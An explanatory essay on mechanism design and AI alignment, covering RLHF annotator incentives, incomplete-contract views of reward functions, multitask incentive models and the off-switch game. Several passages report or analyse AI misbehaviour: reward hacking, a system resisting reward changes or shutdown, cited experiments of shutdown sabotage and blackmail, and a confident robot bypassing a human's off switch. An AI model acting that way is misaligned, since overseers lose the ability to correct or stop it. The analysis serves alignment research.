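# Mechanism design for AI alignment: incomplete contracts and incentives for honest human feedback

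## What goes wrong when people are asked to teach an AI system what they value?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that chooses rules and payments so that people have an incentive to report their private information. For example, when two greedy people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose first, which gives the cutter a reason to make the halves equal without supervision. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that the same methods belong in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want.

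AI developers have two relationships that resemble ones economists study. They hire people, called annotators, to judge a language model's answers, but cannot see what the annotators think or how carefully they read. They also give the AI system a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. This rule works like an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not specify what to do in every circumstance. Problems start with the annotators, because developers build much of the reward function from their judgements.

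### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good example answers, and it has three steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the one she prefers.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a number, so that the answers people chose get higher numbers than the answers they passed over.
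3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on r, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

In symbols, the last step maximises E[r(y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π₀). Here y is an answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the penalty is needed because r is only an estimate. Without it, training can lead the model to answers that exploit the estimate's errors, such as long, repetitive text that scores well but that people dislike. Companies usually run the three steps more than once, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the comparisons and the reward models.

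The second step needs an assumption about how a click relates to a value. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a user asks whether a rent cap would help tenants in his city. Answer A says yes and cites two studies. Answer B sets out the evidence on both sides without giving a verdict. If B has a reward of 2 and A a reward of 1, B should win about 73 comparisons in 100, because the logistic function of the difference, σ(1), is about 0.73. Adding 5 to both rewards would not change that rate, so the developer can learn only differences in reward from comparisons. If B won 73 times in 100, the developer calculates that the difference must be ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

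That inference is sound only if the clicks come from preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list its assumptions: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling many annotators recovers the truth when they disagree. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same formula and therefore on the same assumptions.

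Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, and under Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, an AI system compares answers using written principles at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which also criticises how little transparency there is about the process, so outsiders can't easily tell how large a part human preferences play. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checking as a complement to RLHF, since it applies only where an answer is objectively right or wrong and does not directly cover safety, tone or helpfulness. They add that many systems trained on AI feedback keep some human supervision as an anchor. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preferences and rubrics (written criteria for a good answer) as the dominant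 forms of supervision where no checker exists. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that preference data may matter less in future, but hold that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### The economists' vocabulary

A principal wants something done, and an agent does it. The agent knows or does things the principal cannot see. In the rent-cap example, the developer is the principal and the annotator is the agent. Her opinion of the two answers is hidden information, which economists call her type. How carefully she read them is hidden effort, which creates a problem economists call moral hazard.

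A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns people's reports into an outcome and, where there is money, into payments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which participants send messages to a centre and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. RLHF is a mechanism by that definition, even if nobody designed it as one, because the clicks are the messages and the trained model is the outcome. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that the way a developer elicits feedback helps determine which preferences reach the reward model and what truthful feedback costs.

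Some mechanisms reward people for misreporting their views. Suppose five annotators score answer A from 0 to 100 and the developer trains on the average. Four of them give 30, 40, 50 and 70. The fifth thinks A deserves 60 and wants the final score to be as close to 60 as possible. If she writes 60, the average is 50. If she exaggerates and writes 100, the average is 58, which is closer to what she wants. If the developer instead uses the median, the middle score of the five, the result is 50 whether she writes 60 or 100, and a score below 50 would move the median further from 60.

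A mechanism is incentive compatible when telling the truth is in each participant's interest, given what she expects the others to do. It is strategyproof when telling the truth is best for her whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof if each annotator has one favourite score and likes other scores less the further they are from it. Hurwicz's 1972 notion of incentive compatibility was the stronger one. Later economists loosened the term because it is much easier to find a rule that only has to reward honesty on average, given reasonable expectations about other people. Peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a person's answer against other people's, usually offers only the weaker guarantee.

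### Why it is enough to study honest mechanisms

A designer could ask annotators for almost anything, including clicks, scores, rankings, bets and essays, but doesn't need to search through all these possibilities. By the revelation principle, a mechanism that asks annotators for the truth and gives them an incentive to tell it can achieve any outcome that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour).

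To prove this, suppose the developer averages the annotators' reports, and the annotators have settled into exaggerating, so that anyone whose view is 60 writes 100. The developer could instead ask for honest views, convert each 60 into 100 on the annotator's behalf, and average as before. The outcome would be the same. Lying under the new arrangement would have the same effect as submitting a different number under the old one, and the annotator had already found that no other number served her better, so she has no reason to lie.

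An honest mechanism can still produce a bad outcome, because the honest version of a bad mechanism reproduces the bad result. Some results are also out of reach for every mechanism. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can be strategyproof, leave every participant at least as well off as if she had stayed away, and always produce a fully efficient outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also warns that a mechanism can have multiple equilibria. Truth-telling may be one stable pattern of behaviour, but participants may settle into a worse one, such as everybody clicking without reading.

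For human feedback there is a more basic difficulty. The principle presupposes that the annotator has a type to reveal. She may not.

### One annotator, one pair of answers

If the annotator comparing the two answers about rent caps clicks on A, her click may fail to match her values for several reasons, and the developer sees the same click whatever the reason.

An annotator may have no settled view on a question, such as whether an AI system ought to take sides on housing policy, and the form has no box for "I don't know". Survey researchers call an answer given without any underlying opinion a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so different wording would have produced a different answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They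 found 44 cases in which the same annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The sample is small, and the classification relied partly on content. Widely varying scores for a greeting, for example, counted as non-attitudes because nobody has grounds for a strong opinion about a greeting. Inattention could also produce such scores.

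Higher pay won't improve this annotator's answers, because she has no opinion to report. The developer can repeat some items on another day, reword others, offer a "don't know" option, and give less weight to inconsistent answers. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, also suggests letting annotators discuss a case before they label it and asking them how confident they are.

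An annotator may also not take the trouble to find out which answer she prefers. She would know if she checked the two studies that A cites, but checking takes ten minutes, nobody can see whether she did it, and the fee is the same either way, so she picks the answer that looks more confident. PRISM has a likely example. One annotator scored a reply that merely repeated the prompt at 1 once and at 47 another time, and Ghafouri and colleagues take the 47 as a sign that the annotator had not read it carefully. Incentives are the right tool for this problem. The developer can mix in golden questions, whose right answers it already knows, and attach a bonus to them. The "don't know" button that helped the annotator without a view would give this one a quicker way to finish.

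Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not explain all bad feedback, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and subject in ways that random lapses would not explain. This is a fair argument, although annotators who pass a check may still be careless on other questions.

Finally, she may want to push the model toward her own views. She has read both answers, looked up the studies, and judged B better by the criteria in her instructions. But she campaigns for rent caps and the finished model will talk to many voters, so she clicks on A. Repeating the question will not expose her, because she will click on A again. Neither will golden questions about arithmetic or geography, because she has nothing to gain by getting them wrong. A bonus for careful reading would not help, because she has already read carefully. The rule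 that combines the reports has to change so that a false report gains her nothing, as with the median in the example of the five scores. Strategyproof versions of RLHF attempt this, but Rawat notes that they sacrifice some of the final model's quality.

Feedback can also go wrong when an annotator is sincere, careful and consistent. For example, the annotator may take "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative. The question is then at fault, and the developer has to rewrite it.

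Random clicking and politically motivated answers also affect the reward model differently. Suppose careful, honest annotators would choose B over A 73% of the time. If half of all annotators click at random instead, B's share falls to about 62% and the fitted gap between the rewards shrinks from 1 to about 0.47, but the model still ranks B first. If a third of the annotators instead always choose A for political reasons, B's share falls to about 49%, and the model ranks A first. More data would correct for random clicking, up to a point, but in the political case it would only make the developer more certain of the reversed ranking.

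Real inconsistency is probably more harmful than random clicking because it is linked to how people rate. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this link could be an artifact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything at the top has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

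## Why can a reward function not cover every case?

Even if every annotator has a settled view, reads carefully and reports honestly, the developer has judgements on only a finite set of answers, and the trained model will be asked questions whose answers nobody has judged. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that economists and legal scholars have long studied the same kind of gap in contracts between people.

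### The contract that would leave nothing out

The ideal in contract theory is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, an agent who cared only about her own reward would always do what the principal wants.

In practice, even simple contracts are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It includes no exceptions, but neither party means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

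Reward functions fail in a similar way. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

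Gaps are harder to notice in a reward function than in a contract. If a contract doesn't cover hurricanes, both parties can see when one comes that they never agreed what to do. A reward function returns a number for every input, including inputs that nobody considered, so its gaps are wrong numbers with nothing to mark them. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the contract analogy to language models, treating the model's action, together with a reward that depends on the prompt and the answer, as the contract. A clause such as "no harmful bias" stays incomplete however many examples the developer collects, because the meaning of both "harmful" and "bias" depends on context.

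### Six reasons for gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with reasons for faulty rewards.

| Reason | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The parties do not think of a case | The designer does not think of a side effect |
| Cost of drafting | Another clause costs too much thought and writing | Another reward term costs too much design and engineering |
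| Terms nobody can verify | A court cannot check the fact, or words cannot describe it | No known technique can train a system on it |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The developer expects to change the reward later |
| Completion by a third party | The parties leave the gap to a court | An outside body would settle the case |
| Strategic silence | One party hides what she knows about a case | The designer hides information from the system, or an advanced system hides it from the designer |

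Bounded rationality limits people who design reward functions just as it limits people who write contracts, but the consequences can be worse for AI. A hurricane exposes a gap in a pea contract only by chance, whereas training tries huge numbers of behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well, so it tends to find the cases the designer missed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often earned a higher stated reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. One advantage developers have over contracting parties is that they can run a system thousands of times before releasing it.

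The cost of drafting can be easier to justify for a reward function than for a contract, because a developer can spread it over all of a system's users, while two firms must weigh it against the value of one deal. But a developer who learns the reward from comparisons doesn't draft clauses, and instead buys more comparisons without knowing which missing cases they will cover.

Verification is a different problem for reward functions than for contracts. Both parties to a contract may know that the work was poor but be unable to prove it to a court. A developer both sets and applies the reward, so there is no court to convince. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a technical limit as the equivalent obstacle for AI, but technical limits can change. For example, learning rewards from human feedback lets developers reward qualities that they could not write down as a formula.

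Planned revision closely matches current practice, since companies repeat the steps of RLHF. However, a human agent can refuse new terms or charge for accepting them, whereas a developer can retrain a model without its consent, as long as the model does not interfere. Completion by a third party fits current practice poorly. Courts regularly fill gaps in contracts, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether anyone will need to build similar institutions to resolve ambiguities for machines.

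They doubt the parallel with strategic silence. A supplier may keep quiet about a likely delay because mentioning it would weaken her bargaining position, but a machine does not bargain over its reward. They offer two alternative parallels. Designers sometimes hide information about the training data from a system so that it copes better with new data, but this corrects a distortion in learning and is hardly a move against an opponent. An advanced system might also withhold information from its designers to stop them from rewriting its reward, which is much closer to what economists mean by strategic silence.

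*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework. This is fair, because the parallels give good reasons to expect gaps but do not show where the gaps will be or how much harm they will do.

### Why a system built to serve counts as a strategic party

Economists assume that a human agent has her own interests, which is why the principal has to pay her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a similar conflict arises between an AI system and its designer, even though the designer chooses the system's goal. The system's behaviour follows the stated reward, which differs from what the designer values. Once training starts, the system and the designer each act to do well by a different measure, even if the other does worse as a result.

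*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls a system weakly strategic when it simply pursues the reward it was given, even if that reward differs from what its designers wanted. The boat is an example, since it pursued points at the expense of the race without deceiving or resisting anyone. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to keep its goal. The paper called its ideas about strongly strategic systems speculative, because nobody knew how, or whether, such systems would develop. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. This behaviour is strongly strategic, although a few experiments can't establish how common it is outside them.

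The word "strategic" may still be too strong, because a reward shapes a model during training and is not a wage that the model collects afterwards. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what a trained system is optimising, and that researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences. These doubts matter little for the weak sense of "strategic", which requires only that training favour behaviour that scores well. Similarly, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) requires only that a system behave as if it maximised some objective.

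### How a stronger reward can produce less

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model of what goes wrong when a reward is incomplete. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and writing and drill the skills on the test instead. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to the test.

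In the model, an agent divides her effort among n tasks, in amounts t₁, …, tₙ. The effort costs her C(t), with each additional hour costing more than the last, and brings the principal a benefit B(t). The principal cannot see the effort. He sees signals xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise with variance σᵢ², and pays

w = β + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ.

Here β is a fixed wage and αᵢ is a piece rate on task i. If the noise is independent across tasks and ρ measures how much the agent dislikes risk, this uncertain pay, less the cost of her effort, is worth as much to her as a certain sum of

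β + Σαᵢtᵢ − C(t) − ½ρΣαᵢ²σᵢ².

The principal expects to keep B(t) − β − Σαᵢtᵢ. Adding the two makes the payments cancel, which leaves a joint surplus of

B(t) − C(t) − ½ρΣαᵢ²σᵢ².

The best contract maximises this surplus, given that the agent chooses her own effort. She works on each task until another hour costs her what it pays, so αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the derivative of C with respect to tᵢ.

With a single task, the best piece rate is α = B′/(1 + ρσ²C″). It falls as the measurement gets noisier, and with perfect measurement it equals the full value of the work. Now add a second task that the principal can't measure at all. The best rate on the measured task becomes

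α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

as long as the agent does some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours that the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each additional hour she spends on the measured one. Suppose another hour on either task is worth 1 to the principal and he measures the first task perfectly. If each additional hour there displaces half an hour of the other task, the best rate is 0.5. If it displaces a full hour, the best rate is 0. If it displaces more, the principal should penalise useful work. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate is higher than 1. Better measurement of the first task does not solve the problem, because these figures already assume that it is perfect.

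In the extreme case, a worker on flat pay is willing to put in 10 hours and splits them evenly between a measured and an unmeasured task. The employer needs both, and the value of her work is twice the smaller number of hours, or 2 × 5 = 10. He then introduces a piece rate on the measured task. She raises her total to 12 hours and spends all of them on that task, so the value falls to 2 × 0 = 0, even though the employer would see measured work rise from 5 hours to 12. Even a very small piece rate would have made her stop doing the unmeasured task, because an hour takes her the same effort on either task and only one of them pays.

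Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a home-repair contractor. The client can measure his punctuality but not his attention to detail. They assume that the work is worthless without attention to detail, that the contractor finds time spent on either equally burdensome, and that he is content to work up to some limit without an incentive. Under flat pay he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the client's instructions. If the client pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all his time into being punctual, and the work becomes worthless. If the client penalizes punctuality, he puts no time into it and works fewer hours overall. Flat pay is therefore better than any scheme that adjusts pay linearly with punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

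The model fits some business practice. Managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically have no explicit incentives tied to profit or sales, while franchisees in nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90% of their sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, which gives them a reason to look after it that salaried managers lack.

### Weaker rewards for AI systems

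Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to a self-driving car. Developers can easily reward speed but cannot reliably reward cooperation with other drivers. A strong reward for speed would outweigh the weak one for cooperation, so developers may do better to reward speed less than they could. As an alternative, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This is harder with a car, which has to drive fast and cooperate with other drivers in the same manoeuvre.

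A model learns nothing from a constant reward, so the closest counterpart to flat pay in training is the RLHF penalty, of strength τ, for drifting from the starting model. Only the size of the rewards relative to τ affects the result, so doubling τ has the same effect as halving every reward. The starting model's habits correspond to the worker's unpaid 10 hours. A weak reward preserves those habits, which is useful only if they were good.

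Wang and Huang apply the multi-task model to AI more formally. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output. Each quality i has a true weight wᵢ, and each measured quality also has a weight rᵢ in the reward. The system behaves as if each measured quality had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and each unmeasured one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Here λ is how much the reward, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. They prove that, if returns to effort diminish, unmeasured qualities never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and get strictly less whenever every quality gets some.

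They also claim that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its weight in the reward exceeds its true weight, but this is not always true. Suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1, returns grow with the square root of effort, there are 12 hours to divide, and λ = 0.5. The ideal is 4 hours each. If the reward gives the first quality a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 2, and omits the third, the hours become about 9.4, 2.3 and 0.3. The second quality gets less time than it should, even though its weight in the reward is twice its true weight. The time a quality gets depends on how heavily the reward favours it compared with the others.

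Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as AI systems gain tools, because developers have to check how tools work together as well as how each works alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero. They answer the objection that one evaluator could judge the whole result by arguing that a single score covers only one quality. That answer is weak, since the principal's true objective in their own model is also a single number, and a reward equal to it would cause no distortion. The difficulty is getting all the relevant information into the score.

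### A reward that leaves something out

How bad can an omission get? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a model of a human and a robot, on these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that the human cares about, and her utility U rises with each.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point raising one requires lowering another.
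- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot has a fixed stand-in for her utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes this stand-in as high as it will go.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward function ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

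Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. If the system raises the rewarded pair equally and lowers the other two equally, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, below its starting value, as the rewarded pair reaches 7.07 and the omitted pair reaches 0.

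The loss in this example is modest because zero is a natural floor. The main theorem's condition for unlimited loss is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch to infinity in any direction. If and only if this holds, a low enough floor on any omitted attribute guarantees that the robot will eventually drive utility down to any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes. When the condition holds, the reason is typically that each attribute has diminishing returns.

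Two attributes a and b, with a + b at most 0, are enough to test it. Suppose the human's utility is U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so each further unit lost from an attribute lowers utility by more than the last, and the robot is rewarded only for a. Utility starts at −2 when both are 0, falls to about −148 when a is 5 and b is −5, and falls to about −22,000 when a is 10 and b is −10. If b could not go below −5, utility would fall no further than about −148. If utility were a + b, the condition would fail and the same trades would leave the human's utility unchanged.

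The theorem therefore depends heavily on the floor and on a robot that never stops optimising a fixed reward. Developers do stop training, and they penalise drift from the starting model. Attributes may also rise together. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can improve accuracy and coherence at the same time, so effort on a measured quality may also improve an unmeasured one, though this only reduces the distortion and does not remove it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the behaviour in many known cases of exploited rewards as typically benign. But the cases it cites come from work published between 2015 and 2019, and a boat in a video game can do little damage whatever its reward. These cases are weak evidence about systems that act in settings where the floor is much lower.

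Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the reward omits, so that any gain in the stated reward also benefits the human. They concede that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to let the human revise the reward, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Regular revisions alone guarantee nothing, because a sufficiently destructive robot could do great harm before the first one, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts.

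The human should then reward the attributes that currently bring her the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. She should switch the system off when all four attributes reach 5, which happens to be the best possible state. Combining both remedies leads to the best state in general if U has no increasing returns and the resource constraint is similarly well behaved.

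This solution requires the human to know at every step how much each attribute matters to her, including the ones she could not specify for the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality to future work, but an annotator whose scores for the same greeting vary widely could not supply the revisions their method requires.

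## What fills the gaps in an incomplete specification?

People rely on incomplete contracts every day, and most of these contracts work. Economists and legal scholars attribute this to arrangements outside the contract's wording. Ownership and authority determine who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation, renegotiation lets the parties change the terms, and courts and custom supply missing terms. AI developers can borrow from each, with varying success.

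### Ownership

In the 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that ownership matters because it gives the owner the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the result, two parties' joint profit is highest when the asset belongs to the one whose decisions on those open matters have the larger effect on that profit, which sometimes means selling the firm to the agent.

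Suppose a café manager could spend her evenings training the staff. She would need at least $300 to make the effort worthwhile, and the training would raise profit by $500, but no contract can define good training precisely enough for the owner to pay her for it. If she receives half the profit, she would gain only $250 from the training, so she wouldn't do it. If she buys the café for a fixed price, she keeps all $500 and trains the staff. The owner can share in the gain by setting a higher price. Selling the café works best when the manager has enough money to buy it and doesn't mind the risk.

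An AI system can't buy anything, but an owner's profit is a kind of reward function, so a developer can imitate the sale by rewarding the system for the final results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of software that tags photographs on a social network. Besides accuracy, the developer could reward it for the size of the network, advertising revenue, employee retention, and the absence of bad press. They think all of these probably suffered when Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Similarly, a developer who rewards a news feed only for clicks could also reward it for keeping users on the network for years.

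These wider measures are still incomplete, because a network can grow and earn more while making its users miserable. They are also slow and noisy. One wrong tag among billions has no visible effect on annual revenue, so the system learns almost nothing from it. A complete sale would give the system the true human utility function, but nobody can write that function down, which is why the developer resorted to an incomplete reward in the first place.

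### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

A developer who keeps the right to decide may still have little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often know too little to overrule it.

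In their model, a manager and an employee choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The manager has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, the employee has probability e, and investigating takes effort for both. If the manager knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the employee knows, she accepts his proposal because choosing blindly could turn out much worse, so he has real authority without formal authority.

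The employee gets a benefit b if his own favourite goes ahead. His investigation makes a difference only when the manager is uninformed, so he investigates up to the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(e).

Here g(e) is his cost of investigating, and g′(e) is his marginal cost. He investigates less when the manager is more likely to know the answer already.

This can make the manager worse off. Suppose b = 1 and g′(e) = e, so that e = 1 − E, and the manager's favourite project is worth 1 to her while the employee's favourite is worth 0.9 to her. If she is informed 10% of the time, she can expect about 0.83. If she is informed half the time, she can expect only about 0.73, even before subtracting the cost of her own research, because the employee puts much less effort into his. She has to be informed about 80% of the time to do as well as she did at 10%. If his favourite were worth only 0.3 to her,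 knowing more would always help. An overseer should therefore stay ignorant only if she has good reason to trust the agent's aims.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an advanced AI system's behaviour may depend on what it believes its overseers know, as well as on how often they intervene. The effect on information gathering is less certain for software than for an employee, because reading doesn't tire software. A similar effect could appear if training penalised the system for using computation and rewarded it only when people adopted its proposals.

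Aghion and Tirole also limit the result to work in which nobody knows the best choice in advance. Where both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring improves behaviour. Checking whether a system has deleted logs or copied passwords falls into this second category, so the result is no reason for developers to check less closely.

A larger problem for AI oversight is that the employee may withhold information. Let β be the share of b that he gets when the manager's favourite goes ahead instead of his own. In the model, he helps her become better informed only if β is greater than e. If their aims are far apart, β is low and he stays quiet, so the manager gets the least help from the employee whose choices she most needs to check.

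The manager can also choose an arrangement between full control and full delegation, in which the employee starts without approval and she can stop him later at some cost. She will intervene only when the stakes exceed that cost. This arrangement would suit an AI system that drafts documents, because a person can discard a draft, but not one that sends payments, unless somebody can recover the money.

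### Changing the reward later

If a contract turns out to require the wrong thing, both parties can gain by changing it, but the agent can hold out for payment. How much she can demand depends on what she would have earned under the old terms. A developer normally retrains a model without asking. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system able to resist changes to its reward might have to be "bought out" too.

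Suppose a system expects to score 100 on its first reward function, but would score only 20 by that measure if its developers replaced the function. It would lose 80, so it has an incentive to prevent the change. The developers could promise it compensation, but they would have to offer exactly 80. The system would still resist if they offered 70, and if they offered 90 it would profit from the change and might misbehave to bring it about.

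Switching a system off raises the same difficulty. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend that designers plan for later changes when they choose the first reward. One way is to leave the system unsure that its current reward is right, so that a correction gives it useful information.

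### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a model with a robot and a human. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what it is. It is considering an act worth U to her, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
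- It can propose the act and wait. The human, who knows U, then lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains by leaving the off switch enabled, because the human presses it only when doing so serves their shared goal.

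Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting yields

0.6(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

This is more than 2 only when ε is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general calculation, in which the robot can have any beliefs and the human's error rate can differ between good and bad acts.

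The threshold of 0.4 equals the probability that the act is bad. With stakes of ±10, a robot that leans toward acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot were 95% sure that the act was good, it should wait only if the human's error rate were below 5%. A confident robot therefore has reason to bypass even a fairly competent person.

Sometimes people would not want a machine to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's objective is clear, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. The same reasoning would be dangerous if the car were confident about the wrong route.

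*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. It advises avoiding machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. An ordinary RLHF reward model ignores it in the sense that it gives each answer a single number without indicating how far off that number might be.

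Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that learns nothing from evidence about its user's wishes can't tell which act to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more acts to choose from.

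### Where the argument for deference breaks down

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two other assumptions. The first is that an AI system will value information about what people want. This follows if the system maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But designers might reasonably build a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, which may lead it to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable for realistic problems, so a capable system might not be certain that it will update correctly.

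The second assumption is that the system receives the human's decision accurately. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. On these numbers, if Rob misread her answer more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better not to ask.

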